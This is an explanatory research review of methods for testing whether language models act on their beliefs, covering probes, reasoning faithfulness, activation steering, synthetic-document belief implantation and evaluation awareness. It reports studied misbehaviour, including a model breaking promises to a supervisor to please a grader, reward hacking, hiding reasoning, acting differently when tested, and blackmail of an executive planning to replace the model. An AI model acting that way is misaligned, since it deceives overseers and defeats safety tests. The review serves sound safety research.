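Between reading the clinic's survey and deciding whether to order a test, a model often writes out its reasoning. Its network also computes activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next as the model processes a token. Researchers can read or edit the reasoning of any model that shows it, but they usually need to run the model themselves to read or edit its activations.

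This evidence can help show how a signal affected the choice. In the invented screening example, the model ordered tests in 25 percent of runs after the low signal and 55 percent after the high one. Suppose researchers keep the high signal in the prompt but replace the risk estimate in the model's reasoning with the one it wrote after the low signal. If test orders fall to 35 percent, the written estimate accounts for about 20 of the 30 points. If they stay at 55 percent, the model is using the signal directly or relying on an estimate it did not write down.

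### Information a model contains and information it uses

Researchers train a probe, a small statistical model, to predict a fact from a language model's activations. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations. If it correctly predicts an opponent's card in games it was not trained on, the activations contain information about that card in a simple form. The language model may still not use that information when it bets.

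Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave small models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one in some of them. A linear probe correctly distinguished the corrupted problem from the clean one in more than 98 percent of pairs. But among the corrupted problems, the same probe was close to chance at predicting which ones the model would get wrong. This does not prove that the models ignored the error, because the probe would also fail to predict this if the activations registered every error equally strongly.

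A probe's reading can also differ from what a model states. In four of five tests in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, probes identified hidden facts about games more accurately than the models' own statements did. Such a difference could help expose a model that deliberately misreports its beliefs, but it could also mean that the model is bad at putting its information into words. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers have to change the information and see whether the model's choice changes.

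### Whether the reasoning mentions a hint

A model's written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to the prompt and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, credits Turpin and colleagues with showing in 2023 that models can follow a biasing feature of the prompt without mentioning it. Anthropic based a 2025 test of reasoning models, including its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on Turpin and colleagues' work.

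The results depend on what counts as mentioning a hint. Young (2026) argues in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* that a single figure, such as a 39 percent rate for DeepSeek-R1, is not a fixed property of the model, because another classifier may judge the same reasoning differently.

A more recent paper, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026), studied 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. The researchers gave the models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, with identical wording in either the user's message or the output of a software tool. Among the answers that matched the preference, they measured how often the reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer to it.

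Every model stated this decision less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Models also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from material such as emails. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably eliminate the difference between tool and message. Some answers may have matched the preference by coincidence, in which case there was no decision to mention. Even so, researchers should expect the reasoning to reveal a signal's influence less often when the signal comes from a tool than when it is in the user's message.

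An explanation that omits a hint the model used may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses the two, since a short text cannot describe everything a network computes. In some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness.

In an information experiment, the model's reasoning is most useful for suggesting effects to test. If a model writes that the clinic "seems to want more testing", the signal may have a direct effect, which researchers can test with a new placebo. But reasoning that mentions only the patient's risk doesn't show that nothing else mattered.

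### Whether the answer changes when the reasoning does

Editing the reasoning provides more direct evidence. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short, paraphrased it or added mistakes, and checked whether the final answer changed. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), they found that larger and more capable models seemed less faithful, and that models varied widely in how much they relied on their written reasoning. The same review describes later work which found that this reliance depends more on the problem's difficulty and the model's training than on the model's size.

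*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives an example in which a model has written that a girl with 5 apples buys 3 more, for a total of 8. The researchers change this to 7 more, for a total of 12. The model may ignore the change and continue with 8, point out that the problem says 3, or carry the 12 forward. The final answer is 8 in the first two cases, but only a model that points out the mistake has clearly read the edited step. Researchers who recorded only final answers would miss this difference.

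*Auditing Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness for Trustworthy AI* tested newer models. Saffarini inserted errors into the reasoning of eleven models on 30 problems, then asked each model for one answer that followed the altered reasoning and another worked out from scratch. Overall faithfulness was 56.1 percent, with the newest large models scoring 67 to 69 percent, older ones 50 to 59 and the smallest 35 to 42. This pattern runs against the 2023 finding that more capable models seemed less faithful, but the tests differ. Because Saffarini asked for an answer that followed the reasoning, the scores partly measure how well models follow that instruction.

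If editing a reasoning step doesn't change a model's answer, that is weak evidence that the model ignores its reasoning. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing a single step rarely matters, even when the step is important, because the model can recover the same information from other steps. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), replacing certain steps with text from other problems changed accuracy by 0.2 percentage points overall, but lowered it by 8.8 points on one logic benchmark where steps depend closely on each other. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) includes a test that replaces all of the reasoning with an ellipsis, which removes the repeated information but cannot show which part mattered.

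Models could also behave differently if they noticed the tampering. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that recent reasoning models were only slightly able to detect edits and struggled to identify what had changed. This makes suspicion a less likely explanation for the results, though a model can correct a wrong number without suspecting that anyone inserted it.

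Edits are most informative when researchers can predict the result. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses edits that imply a particular new answer and counts how often the model switches to it. This is more informative than measuring a fall in accuracy, which could happen just because the edit confused the model. In the screening task, changing a written risk from 55 to 30 percent should stop the model from ordering a test when the threshold is 50 percent, but not when it is 20.

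### From reasoning to a decision in poker

Wang used Texas Hold'em poker to separate two ways a model's reasoning might fail to guide its action: the stated decision may not follow from the reasoning, or the action may not follow from the stated decision.

Wang asked models to write an explicit decision, such as "call", just before acting, and their actions almost always matched it. The mismatch rate was 0.7 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4 percent for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When a simple program instead inferred the decision from phrases in the reasoning, the apparent mismatch rate was 26.4 percent for Haiku and 22.0 percent for Gemini. Most of that was measurement error, because players often mention several possible actions in their reasoning before settling on one.

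These low rates provide little evidence about beliefs. The model wrote its decision and its action in the same response, so its action only had to repeat its decision.

To examine the earlier step, Wang had models write down their equity (their estimated chance of winning), the pot odds, a rule and a decision. The pot odds are the cost of staying in, divided by the pot after paying it:

pot odds = cost of calling / (pot + cost of calling)

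If the pot is 15 chips and calling costs 10, the pot odds are 10/25, so calling breaks even at a 40 percent chance of winning. Under Wang's rule, a player should fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 5 points above them, and otherwise call.

Wang compared the decisions with a reference that applied a similar rule to simulated chances of winning (equity). About 38 percent of Haiku's errors came from poor estimates of equity, and 29 percent were close calls. In the remaining 33 percent, the decision contradicted the rule and the estimates the model had just written. In one case, Haiku put its equity at 42 percent and the pot odds at 16.7 percent. Under the rule it should have raised, but it only called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Of these contradictions, 99.5 percent were in the cautious direction. Such contradictions made up only 8.4 percent of DeepSeek-Reasoner's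 errors.

Wang describes the rule as the agent's own, but the prompt supplied it and told the model to write it down. The rule is also crude, since calling with a 42 percent chance of winning against several opponents can be sensible. Some of the contradictions may therefore be disagreements with the rule. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut contradictions from 13.9 to 6.8 percent of decisions.

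In an information experiment, a model showing this pattern would appear to need a higher stated chance of winning before it raised, but a further increase in that chance could still change its decision. Untreated runs would reveal this higher threshold.

### The belief-action gap

In their grid-world study, Okcu and colleagues tried to measure how far an agent's moves fall short of what its internal information supports. They trained probes on the activations of gpt-oss-20b to estimate the probability of each possible game state, which consisted of where the agent was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They then used the model's moves to infer how much it valued each state.

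The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best available move minus the expected value of the move the model made, both calculated under the decoded belief:

R = max<sub>a′</sub> E<sub>s∼q</sub>[g(T(s, a′))] − E<sub>s∼q</sub>[g(T(s, a))]

Here *q* is the decoded belief about the state *s*, *a* is the model's move, T(s, a) is the state the move leads to, and *g* is the inferred value of that state. In an example Okcu and colleagues constructed, the agent moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47, while moving up has an expected value of 3.95. The gap is 1.48, and it would be zero if the agent had moved up.

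Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to move immediately to 0.268 when it could reason first. The decoded beliefs became less precise after reasoning. In states outside its training data, the probe identified the agent's exact position 34.8 percent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 percent afterwards. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the moves more consistent with the model's beliefs without making its beliefs about the grid more precise.

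The inferred values make that conclusion uncertain. They predicted only 29.2 percent of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2 percent after it, compared with 25 percent for random guessing among four moves. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the values to the model's own moves separately for each stage, so a better fit after reasoning could shrink the gap even if the model used its beliefs no better than before. The loss of precision is ambiguous too. The probes read only the last few tokens before the move, and the full grid was still in the prompt, so the model did not need to store its position in those tokens.

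The model's answers to direct questions also changed little as it reasoned. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one of its six answers about the grid switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. However, the answers were already about 83 percent accurate, and this count does not capture changes in confidence.

The model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, usually well before the model wrote down its decision. This matters for other experiments because a probability that researchers ask for at the end may come after the choice is settled. Copying the context at several earlier points and asking for both the probability and the choice in each copy would show whether the belief moves before the choice does.

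### Inserted sentences that name an action

Okcu and colleagues could easily change the model's move by adding a sentence to its reasoning stating that its second choice was the correct move. In the 201 cases they analysed, the model always switched if it had given its eventual move a probability below 70 percent, and switched 62.5 percent of the time if that probability was at least 95 percent. Adding a neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6 percent of all cases.

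This is not evidence about the effect of a belief, because the inserted sentence is a recommendation that the model could follow without changing its beliefs about any wall or door.

*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) addresses a related problem in models that navigate physical spaces. A model might turn right after reading altered reasoning just because the text contains the words "turn right". To check, the researchers kept plausible reasoning and reversed only the direction it recommended. This tests whether the model follows a conclusion, but the text still tells the model which action to take. A belief treatment would change a fact, such as whether the corridor on the right is blocked, and leave the model to work out where to go.

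### Editing activations

Researchers can edit a model's activations without using words. In steering, they use a probe to find a direction in the activations associated with some piece of information, then add a multiple of that direction while the model runs.

Okcu and colleagues tried to steer gpt-oss-20b towards particular moves by editing up to 12 tokens at the end of its reasoning. The model made the intended move in 3.6 percent of cases, the same rate as after a random edit of the same size. Replacing all the activations at those tokens with activations from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8 percent of cases. Like the inserted sentences, these edits targeted the move, not a belief about the grid.

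*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* comes closer to a belief treatment. The researchers steered Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b towards believing a hidden fact about a game, such as that an opponent held a high card. They then compared the models' actions with their actions when the fact was true.

Suppose a model chooses option A in 60 percent of runs, but in only 30 percent when its opponent really follows a different strategy. If steering the model towards believing its opponent follows that strategy lowers the share to 50 percent, the gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 20. The researchers counted how often steering narrowed this gap, which would happen about half the time by chance.

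| Game | Belief that researchers steered | Trials in which actions moved closer to the true case |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated game with two options | The opponent's strategy | About 70 percent |
| Simplified poker | The opponent's card | As low as about 50 percent, for gpt-oss-20b |
| The Chameleon, a word game with a hidden impostor | The secret word | About 50 percent |

The result in the repeated game suggests that the belief has some influence on the choice. The failures are harder to interpret. In The Chameleon, the researchers could not train an ordinary probe for the secret word, and their substitute also identified it poorly. In poker, an opponent with a high card also bets differently, so the comparison includes the model's response to those bets. Steering only the model's belief about the card should not fully reproduce that response.

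In a separate analysis of the repeated game, without steering, choosing the best response to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 percent of games. Part of the shortfall came from a preference for the letter A. Models often gave the better option a probability above 90 percent when it was labeled A, but a much lower one when it was labeled B. The prompt asked for only a letter, so these results may not apply to models that reason first. With GPT-5.4 mini, the shortfall largely disappeared in games with two options but returned in games with three.

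Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that activation edits can work well in a simpler setting. They gave six open models long sequences of letters from a process that switches between hidden states, each with its own tendency to produce certain letters. The best prediction of the next letter depends on the probability of each hidden state, given the letters so far. Linear probes at the best layer explained 83 to 99 percent of the variation in these probabilities.

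The researchers then edited the activations at the last ten letters to represent a different belief about the hidden state. The models' predictions shifted towards what that belief implied. Inserting a random belief did not produce this shift, so disrupting the activations was not enough to cause it. However, the models only made predictions and had no decision to make. Editing the belief also changes information about the next letter, so the edit may have altered the predictions through that information rather than through a belief about the hidden state.

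### Combining these tests with a prompt treatment

The prompt treatment should remain the main experiment because models in ordinary use usually receive new facts through the prompt. Researchers can then edit the reasoning and, where possible, the activations in the same cases.

The discussions in the sample protocol contain no numbers, so a version of the protocol meant for editing should ask the model to end each discussion with a risk estimate. Researchers would take a discussion written after the high signal and rewrite the estimate, and any sentences that support it, to match the low signal, without mentioning testing. They would also make the opposite change to a discussion written after the low signal, and paraphrase some discussions without changing the estimate, as a placebo. They should compare each edited discussion with its own original, because beliefs differ between lines of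 reasoning.

Suppose editing the written estimate to be low reduces test orders from 55 to 35 percent when the survey figure is high, and editing it to be high raises them from 25 to 45 percent when the survey figure is low. Both changes are 20 points, which suggests that the estimate and the survey have separate effects that add together. If the second edit had no effect, the estimate would matter only in combination with the high survey figure, and no simple division of the 30-point difference between 55 and 25 percent would be correct. Asking for the risk again in another copy would show whether the model used the edited estimate or returned to the survey figure.

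With an open model, researchers can train a probe to predict patients' risk on cases without the signal, then check that the signal moves the decoded risk. They can then steer the activations by about the same amount and compare the model's choices with those it makes after the real signal. Random edits of equal size would show how much disruption alone changes the choices. Much larger edits are less informative because they can produce activations that never occur in ordinary use.

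The edit also needs a check that does not involve the choice, such as whether it changes the stated risk. If it raises the stated risk from 30 to 50 percent but leaves test orders unchanged in cases that cross the threshold, the model probably reports one estimate and acts on something else. If it changes neither, the edit may have failed.

An activation edit can fail even if the model uses the belief. The edited direction may capture only part of the belief, or the edit may come at the wrong layer or after the choice is settled. The model can also recover the original information from the survey, which is still in the prompt. When Balcells and colleagues edited early layers, later layers often restored the original prediction, which suggests such recovery. So if changing the survey moves both stated risks and test orders by consistent amounts, a failed edit is only weak evidence that the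 belief doesn't drive the choice.

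## Putting the fact in by training instead of in the prompt

Researchers can teach the model the clinic's survey finding through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, instead of putting the survey in the prompt. When the model later assesses a patient, its prompt contains the patient's profile and the consequences of each error, but no survey number to copy, no alarming sentence, and nothing the model could mistake for a request to order more tests.

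*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives two more reasons to put the fact in by training. A model may disbelieve an implausible claim in its prompt, and a capable model may recognize the claim as part of a test and do what it thinks the evaluator wants.

Training has side effects of its own, because it changes the weights a model uses for every task. A model trained on thousands of medical documents might adopt a gloomier tone or a different persona, or reason less well, and any of these could change which tests it orders without changing its estimate of the risk. Standard benchmarks can miss such damage. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found that training a model on documents about one false fact barely changed its scores on three common benchmarks but made it worse at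 telling real things from invented ones.

Long documents can also change more beliefs than one sentence does. Articles explaining why kidney disease is common in a town may mention late diagnosis, and the model may infer that a missed case is more dangerous there.

### Installing a belief with synthetic documents

In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers train a model on invented documents that treat a claim as settled fact. Anthropic published a recipe in April 2025, and Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply a version of it changes what a model believes. One of their false claims was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Their method had five steps:

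1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including supporting background and consequences.
2. Have a language model list types of document, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, and then specific ideas for each type.
3. Have it write the documents in full, then criticize and revise them.
4. Put the same short marker at the start of every document, and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these measures, the trained model tends to mention the claim in unrelated conversations.
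5. Fine-tune the model to predict the next token of each document, as in its original training. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages for each claim.

The variety of the documents matters. Training on paraphrases of the original description produced beliefs that generalized less well.

Højmark and colleagues changed the fourth step by leaving out the marker and the web pages, because models in their early experiments could state the new fact when asked but often did not use it in tasks. Even then, in some tasks models rarely recalled the fact. An experiment that finds no change in choices therefore needs evidence that the model recalled the fact during the task.

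### Testing how deep the belief goes

Slocum and colleagues define the depth of a belief as how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They implanted 24 false facts of varying plausibility in Llama 3.3 70B and ran three kinds of test.

The first was generalization to indirect questions. Without mentioning the false temperature, the researchers asked the models to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Both the trained models and models that had only received a persuasive prompt usually answered as if the fact were true.

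Models trained on a false fact mostly kept the belief when challenged, while models given the fact in a prompt often gave it up. The researchers challenged each model by telling it that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense, by asking it to find errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and by having a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Trained models were less consistent about the least plausible facts. One used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems but identified the law as false when asked to criticize a text about it.

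In the third test, a probe of the model's internal representations, trained to separate ordinary true statements from false ones, classified most implanted facts as true, whether they were implanted by training or by prompting. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained probes to pick out the false ones. These probes identified most of the false facts but missed the most plausible, such as invented events dated after the model's original training. A probe can also detect quirks of the documents, so its ability to identify a false fact does not show that the model disbelieves it.

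An information experiment needs less than this, because a model that abandons a belief after four turns of argument may still act on it in a single decision. But the experiment needs a graded belief, such as that a risk is 25 or 45 percent, and these tests mostly measured whether an answer fitted the false version of the world or the true one.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking an implanted belief requires the same methods as checking any other belief, so a trained model could still be playing a role. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) give a more concrete warning. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Reward hacking means earning a high score through a loophole, such as exiting a program before its tests run. The trained model then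 expressed the documents' view when asked about it directly, in related tasks and in debates.

Jose and Stastny next trained the model on coding problems that it could pass by cheating. Learning to cheat can make a model deceptive or harmful in other situations. In their experiments, describing cheating as acceptable in the training prompt prevented this, but training on the documents did not. The four models trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misaligned behaviour after learning to cheat, while five models without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

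The documents did work when they created a new association. After training on texts that linked reward hacking with consequentialism, models that learned to cheat gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Anthropic similarly reports that two models with identical later training can adopt different values, depending on which description of intended behaviour they learned from first. These results suggest that an information experiment would work better with facts the model has no earlier view on, such as the rate of a disease in an invented town.

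### Opposite documents, opposite choices

Højmark and colleagues came closest to running an information experiment through training. They wanted to know whether a model does what it believes its grader rewards, even when its developers want something else. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers during training. They used checkpoints (saved stages) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

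One copy of a late checkpoint learned from training documents that the grader rewards finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second copy learned that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants tasks finished. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and to choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The copy that had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks broke its promise in 87 percent of runs, compared with 9 percent for the other copy. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

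The documents described what the grader and the leadership prefer, but not how a model responds. If the documents had shown models breaking promises to please a grader, the copies could have simply imitated those models.

Comparing models trained on opposite documents also avoided a misleading result. Both copies of the earlier checkpoint broke their promises much less often after this training, probably because all the documents made honesty more prominent. A before-and-after comparison would have suggested that learning about a grader that rewards finishing the task made the model more honest.

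The design does not isolate the effect of either belief, because the documents reversed the grader's preference and the leadership's at the same time. The 78-point gap measures how much more the grader's preference counted than the leadership's. Højmark and colleagues had a good reason to reverse both. When they changed only one party's preference, models inferred that other parties shared it. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favored a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must agree, and adopted the style.

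### Three pairs of beliefs about the self

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, a study from October 2026, shows why researchers should predict a different behaviour for each belief. It used three pairs of opposed beliefs: being worthless or worthy, unlovable or lovable, and incapable or capable. The pairs come from psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that a few core beliefs about the self organize how people react to, explain and cope with events.

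The researchers fine-tuned ten open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. For each belief, they trained them on about 343 short replies to everyday situations such as a late bus, written as the immediate thoughts of someone who held that belief. The situations and questions were the same for every belief, and the replies almost never named the belief.

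They then gave each model a questionnaire with 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one per belief. Some questions resembled the training material, but others asked about memories, the causes of events or general rules for living. On five kinds of question unlike the training material, the models chose the reply matching their trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training.

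The behavioural tests were not obviously related to the training replies. Before running each test, the researchers named the pair of beliefs that should affect it most. The table shows the result for the negative belief minus the result for the positive one, in percentage points, for one set of Llama-3.1-8B models.

| Behaviour | Worthless minus worthy | Unlovable minus lovable | Incapable minus capable |
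|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a need of one's own | −12.6 | −6.2 | −4.7 |
| Answering "I don't know" | +2.7 | +2.7 | +6.8 |
| Giving up on hard problems | +13.6 | +3.2 | +13.0 |
| Stopping after being told an answer is wrong | +12.5 | +7.7 | +12.8 |
| Accuracy on social reasoning | −9.2 | −8.8 | −8.2 |
| Accuracy on factual questions | −2.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

In all five sets of models tested, as predicted, belief in one's own worth had the largest effect on stating a need, and belief in one's own competence had the largest effect on answering "I don't know". When "I don't know" was not an option, models trained to believe they were incapable answered about as many questions correctly as those trained to believe they were capable, so the second effect was not due to lost knowledge. On the questions that both could answer, the incapable models chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often. They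 had not just picked up the phrase from training, since it appeared in only 4 of the 343 replies written for the incapable belief and 5 of those written for the worthless one.

Negative beliefs in general affected stated confidence, giving up on hard problems, trust in others and accuracy on social reasoning. So if someone had predicted that models trained to believe they were incapable would give up more often, the prediction would have come true, but it would not have shown that a belief about competence drives persistence. A general change in mood could explain that result, but it cannot easily explain why one belief mostly affected stating needs and another mostly affected saying "I don't know".

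The effects of each belief were less distinct in Gemma-4-E4B, where "I don't know" answers rose by 11.9 points with the incapable belief but also by 7.4 and 6.2 points with the other two. Some predictions failed. The unlovable belief produced no clear, distinctive change in behaviour, and models with positive beliefs accepted unfavourable divisions in a negotiation more often, although the theory predicted the opposite.

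Accuracy on factual questions served as the control, since a model's belief about itself should not change it. It differed by at most 2.5 points within each pair in the Llama and Gemma models, but was 1.5 to 5.5 points lower with negative beliefs in Qwen3-8B. The control also covers only one ability. Accuracy on social reasoning fell by 4 to 18 points with every negative belief, so training may have impaired the models in ways that factual accuracy does not measure.

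The training replies show how a character thinks, so the models may have learned a persona instead of a fact about themselves. When the researchers removed the instruction to speak as an ordinary person with a counsellor, the shift on the questionnaire fell to 44 to 88 percent of its original size. Putting the belief in the prompt also reproduced the behavioural effects in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. For a fact such as the rate of a disease, synthetic documents are safer because they don't have to include a character's reactions.

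### A randomized version

The kidney disease experiment could use training as follows. No published study appears to have run this design.

1. Invent a town and write two descriptions of it, identical except that chronic kidney disease affects either 50 or 10 percent of residents over 60. For the placebo, the same percentages describe how many residents prefer morning appointments.
2. Generate documents from each description. Exclude any that mention screening, the cost of a missed case, or how doctors or AI systems respond to the figure.
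3. Train several copies of the model on each signal, assigning copies at random. Give each copy its own seed, which fixes random details of training such as the order of the documents, and its own newly generated set of documents.
4. Check that each copy has learned the figure, using direct questions and indirect ones, such as how many dialysis places the town needs. Also compare the copies' tone, general ability and rate of unusable answers.
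5. In fresh contexts, show every copy the same 100 patients, once as residents of the town and once as residents of another place. Ask for the probability and the decision in separate branches of the same discussion, as in the prompt version.
6. Average all the answers from each copy, and compare the averages between signals.

Separate sets of documents are necessary because a quirk of one set would otherwise look like an effect of the signal. Slocum and colleagues found, for example, that synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text. If every high-signal copy were trained on the same unusually dramatic documents, repeating the training with more seeds would not reveal the problem.

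The placebo shows the effect of this kind of training apart from the signal. In the first-person study, training on emotionally neutral replies made three models choose "worthy" answers 14 to 24 points more often, so the untrained model would have been a poor baseline.

Patients from elsewhere provide a further control. Suppose the high-signal copies state an average risk of 45 percent for residents of the town and order the test for 50 percent of them, while the low-signal copies state 25 percent and order it for 26 percent. For patients from elsewhere, both groups state the same risk, but the high-signal copies order the test 4 percentage points more often. Training has probably made the high-signal copies slightly more cautious in general. If that caution raises testing equally for both kinds of patient, the belief effect is (24 − 4) / 20, or 1.0.

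### Why the trained copy is the unit

Researchers can randomly assign a signal to every run when it goes in the prompt, but only once per trained copy when they put it in by training. Every later answer from a copy comes from the same weights, so if an accident of training makes that copy order more tests, the accident affects all 10,000 of its runs. Adding runs only lets researchers measure the accident's effect more precisely.

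Such accidents can be large. In the first-person study, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same replies with three seeds. The incapable models changed their answers after an objection more often than the capable ones did, and the gap was 37 points with one seed, 11 with another and 47 with the third. Other effects varied much less between seeds. The effect on "I don't know" answers, for example, ranged from 6.8 to 8.7 points. With only one trained copy per signal, researchers cannot tell whether the effect they measured is steady or varies widely between seeds.

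Suppose the share of test orders has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points across copies trained on the same signal. With *k* copies per signal and many runs of each, the difference in mean share between the high and low signals has a standard error of 8 × √(2/*k*) points. Having few copies also limits a permutation test, which reassigns the labels "high" and "low" among the copies. When there are few possible arrangements, the p-value cannot be very small, as in Helm and Priebe's test of paraphrases.

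| Copies per signal | Standard error of the difference | Smallest possible two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.3 points | 1 |
| 3 | 6.5 points | 0.10 |
| 4 | 5.7 points | 0.03 |
| 6 | 4.6 points | 0.002 |
| 12 | 3.3 points | below 0.001 |

Jose and Stastny analysed their results this way. All four models trained on the documents scored higher than all five of the others. There are 126 ways to choose four models out of nine, so the p-value was 1/126, or 0.008, the smallest their design allowed.

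Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies per checkpoint for their main experiment, but only one for each combination of coding style, pair of authorities and direction. Their intervals for the broken promises come from running each copy about 300 times and leave out variation between training runs. A second task gave similar results, but it used the same copies, so it couldn't show whether that variation had affected the results. The 78-point gap at the late checkpoint is probably too large to be due to such variation, but the 16-point gap at the earlier checkpoint might be.

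Training six copies of the model on each of the high, low and placebo signals would take 18 training runs. Højmark and colleagues used about 10 million tokens of documents for each description. At that amount per copy, the runs would need about 180 million tokens, while the prompt version needs a few sentences. Training also requires access to the model's weights or to a company's fine-tuning service.

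Researchers could get more from each training run by teaching one copy of the model about many towns. Slocum and colleagues put 40 facts into a single model, so a copy could plausibly learn the disease rates of 20 invented towns. Researchers would randomize towns within each copy, giving ten the high rate and ten the low one. If training made the copy's tone gloomier, the change would affect all 20 towns and largely cancel out when comparing the two groups. But the copy might confuse the towns or conclude that the disease is common everywhere, which would shrink the difference in its stated beliefs.

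Sutradhar and Roger offer a compromise that requires less training. They trained one model on documents about thousands of facts, placing the relevant fact in a special tag in the prompt, so that the model would learn to treat whatever the tag contained as its own knowledge. After training on 10,000 facts, the model answered simple questions as if a new false fact were true, without citing the prompt, 86 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the original model. Researchers could then use one trained model with any number of signals and again randomize the signal in every run of the experiment. But the fact is back in the prompt when the model chooses, so it can affect the choice directly. Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag, and acknowledge that this may have taught it to hide its source without changing how much it believed the fact.

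## Testing whether a model acts on its belief that it is being evaluated

Developers use safety tests to predict how a model will behave in ordinary use. If a model behaves well because it believes it is in a test, the results make it look safer than it is. Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave badly in a simulation because its actions there have no real consequences.

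Researchers can use the same information experiment to study a model's belief that it is being evaluated. The stated belief is the probability the model gives that it is in a test, the treatment is a cue about whether it is, and the choice is whether it takes a harmful or dishonest action.

The possibility that models act on this belief has already made some safety results less convincing. According to Fortune (2025), the testing organization Apollo Research could not rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness of being tested. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests from the system card (safety report) for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often said it recognized the tests, according to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

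### How well models recognize tests

In *Evaluation Faking*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sent 313 harmful requests to 17 models and had another model check whether each model's written reasoning mentioned a test. With no cue in the prompt, no model mentioned one in more than 12 percent of runs. Recognition can grow during training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that o3's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 2 percent of such tests early in one phase of training and 20.6 percent later, although that phase included no alignment tests. In June 2026, Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to near the level of American models within months.

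These figures cover only what models write. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for the belief in the activations of six open models. In every model, a probe at the best layer distinguished test questions from ordinary conversations much better than chance. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and the probe's reading barely predicted which answers did. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, about what random directions in the activations produced. The probe may also have responded to the style of benchmark questions rather than to a belief about being tested.

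Researchers can also ask the model directly. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) shows a model the record of a finished task and asks whether it came from an evaluation. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that such questions cannot show whether the model recognized the test during the task, because the question itself may prompt the suspicion.

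### Sorting runs by what the model says

The best-known comparison comes from Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, in which models managed a fictional company's email. The model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, so it could blackmail him. One version included a notice instructing Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in an evaluation or in real deployment before proceeding.

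| What the model concluded | Share of 500 runs | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| The situation is real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| The situation is an evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| No conclusion | 13.8% | Not reported |

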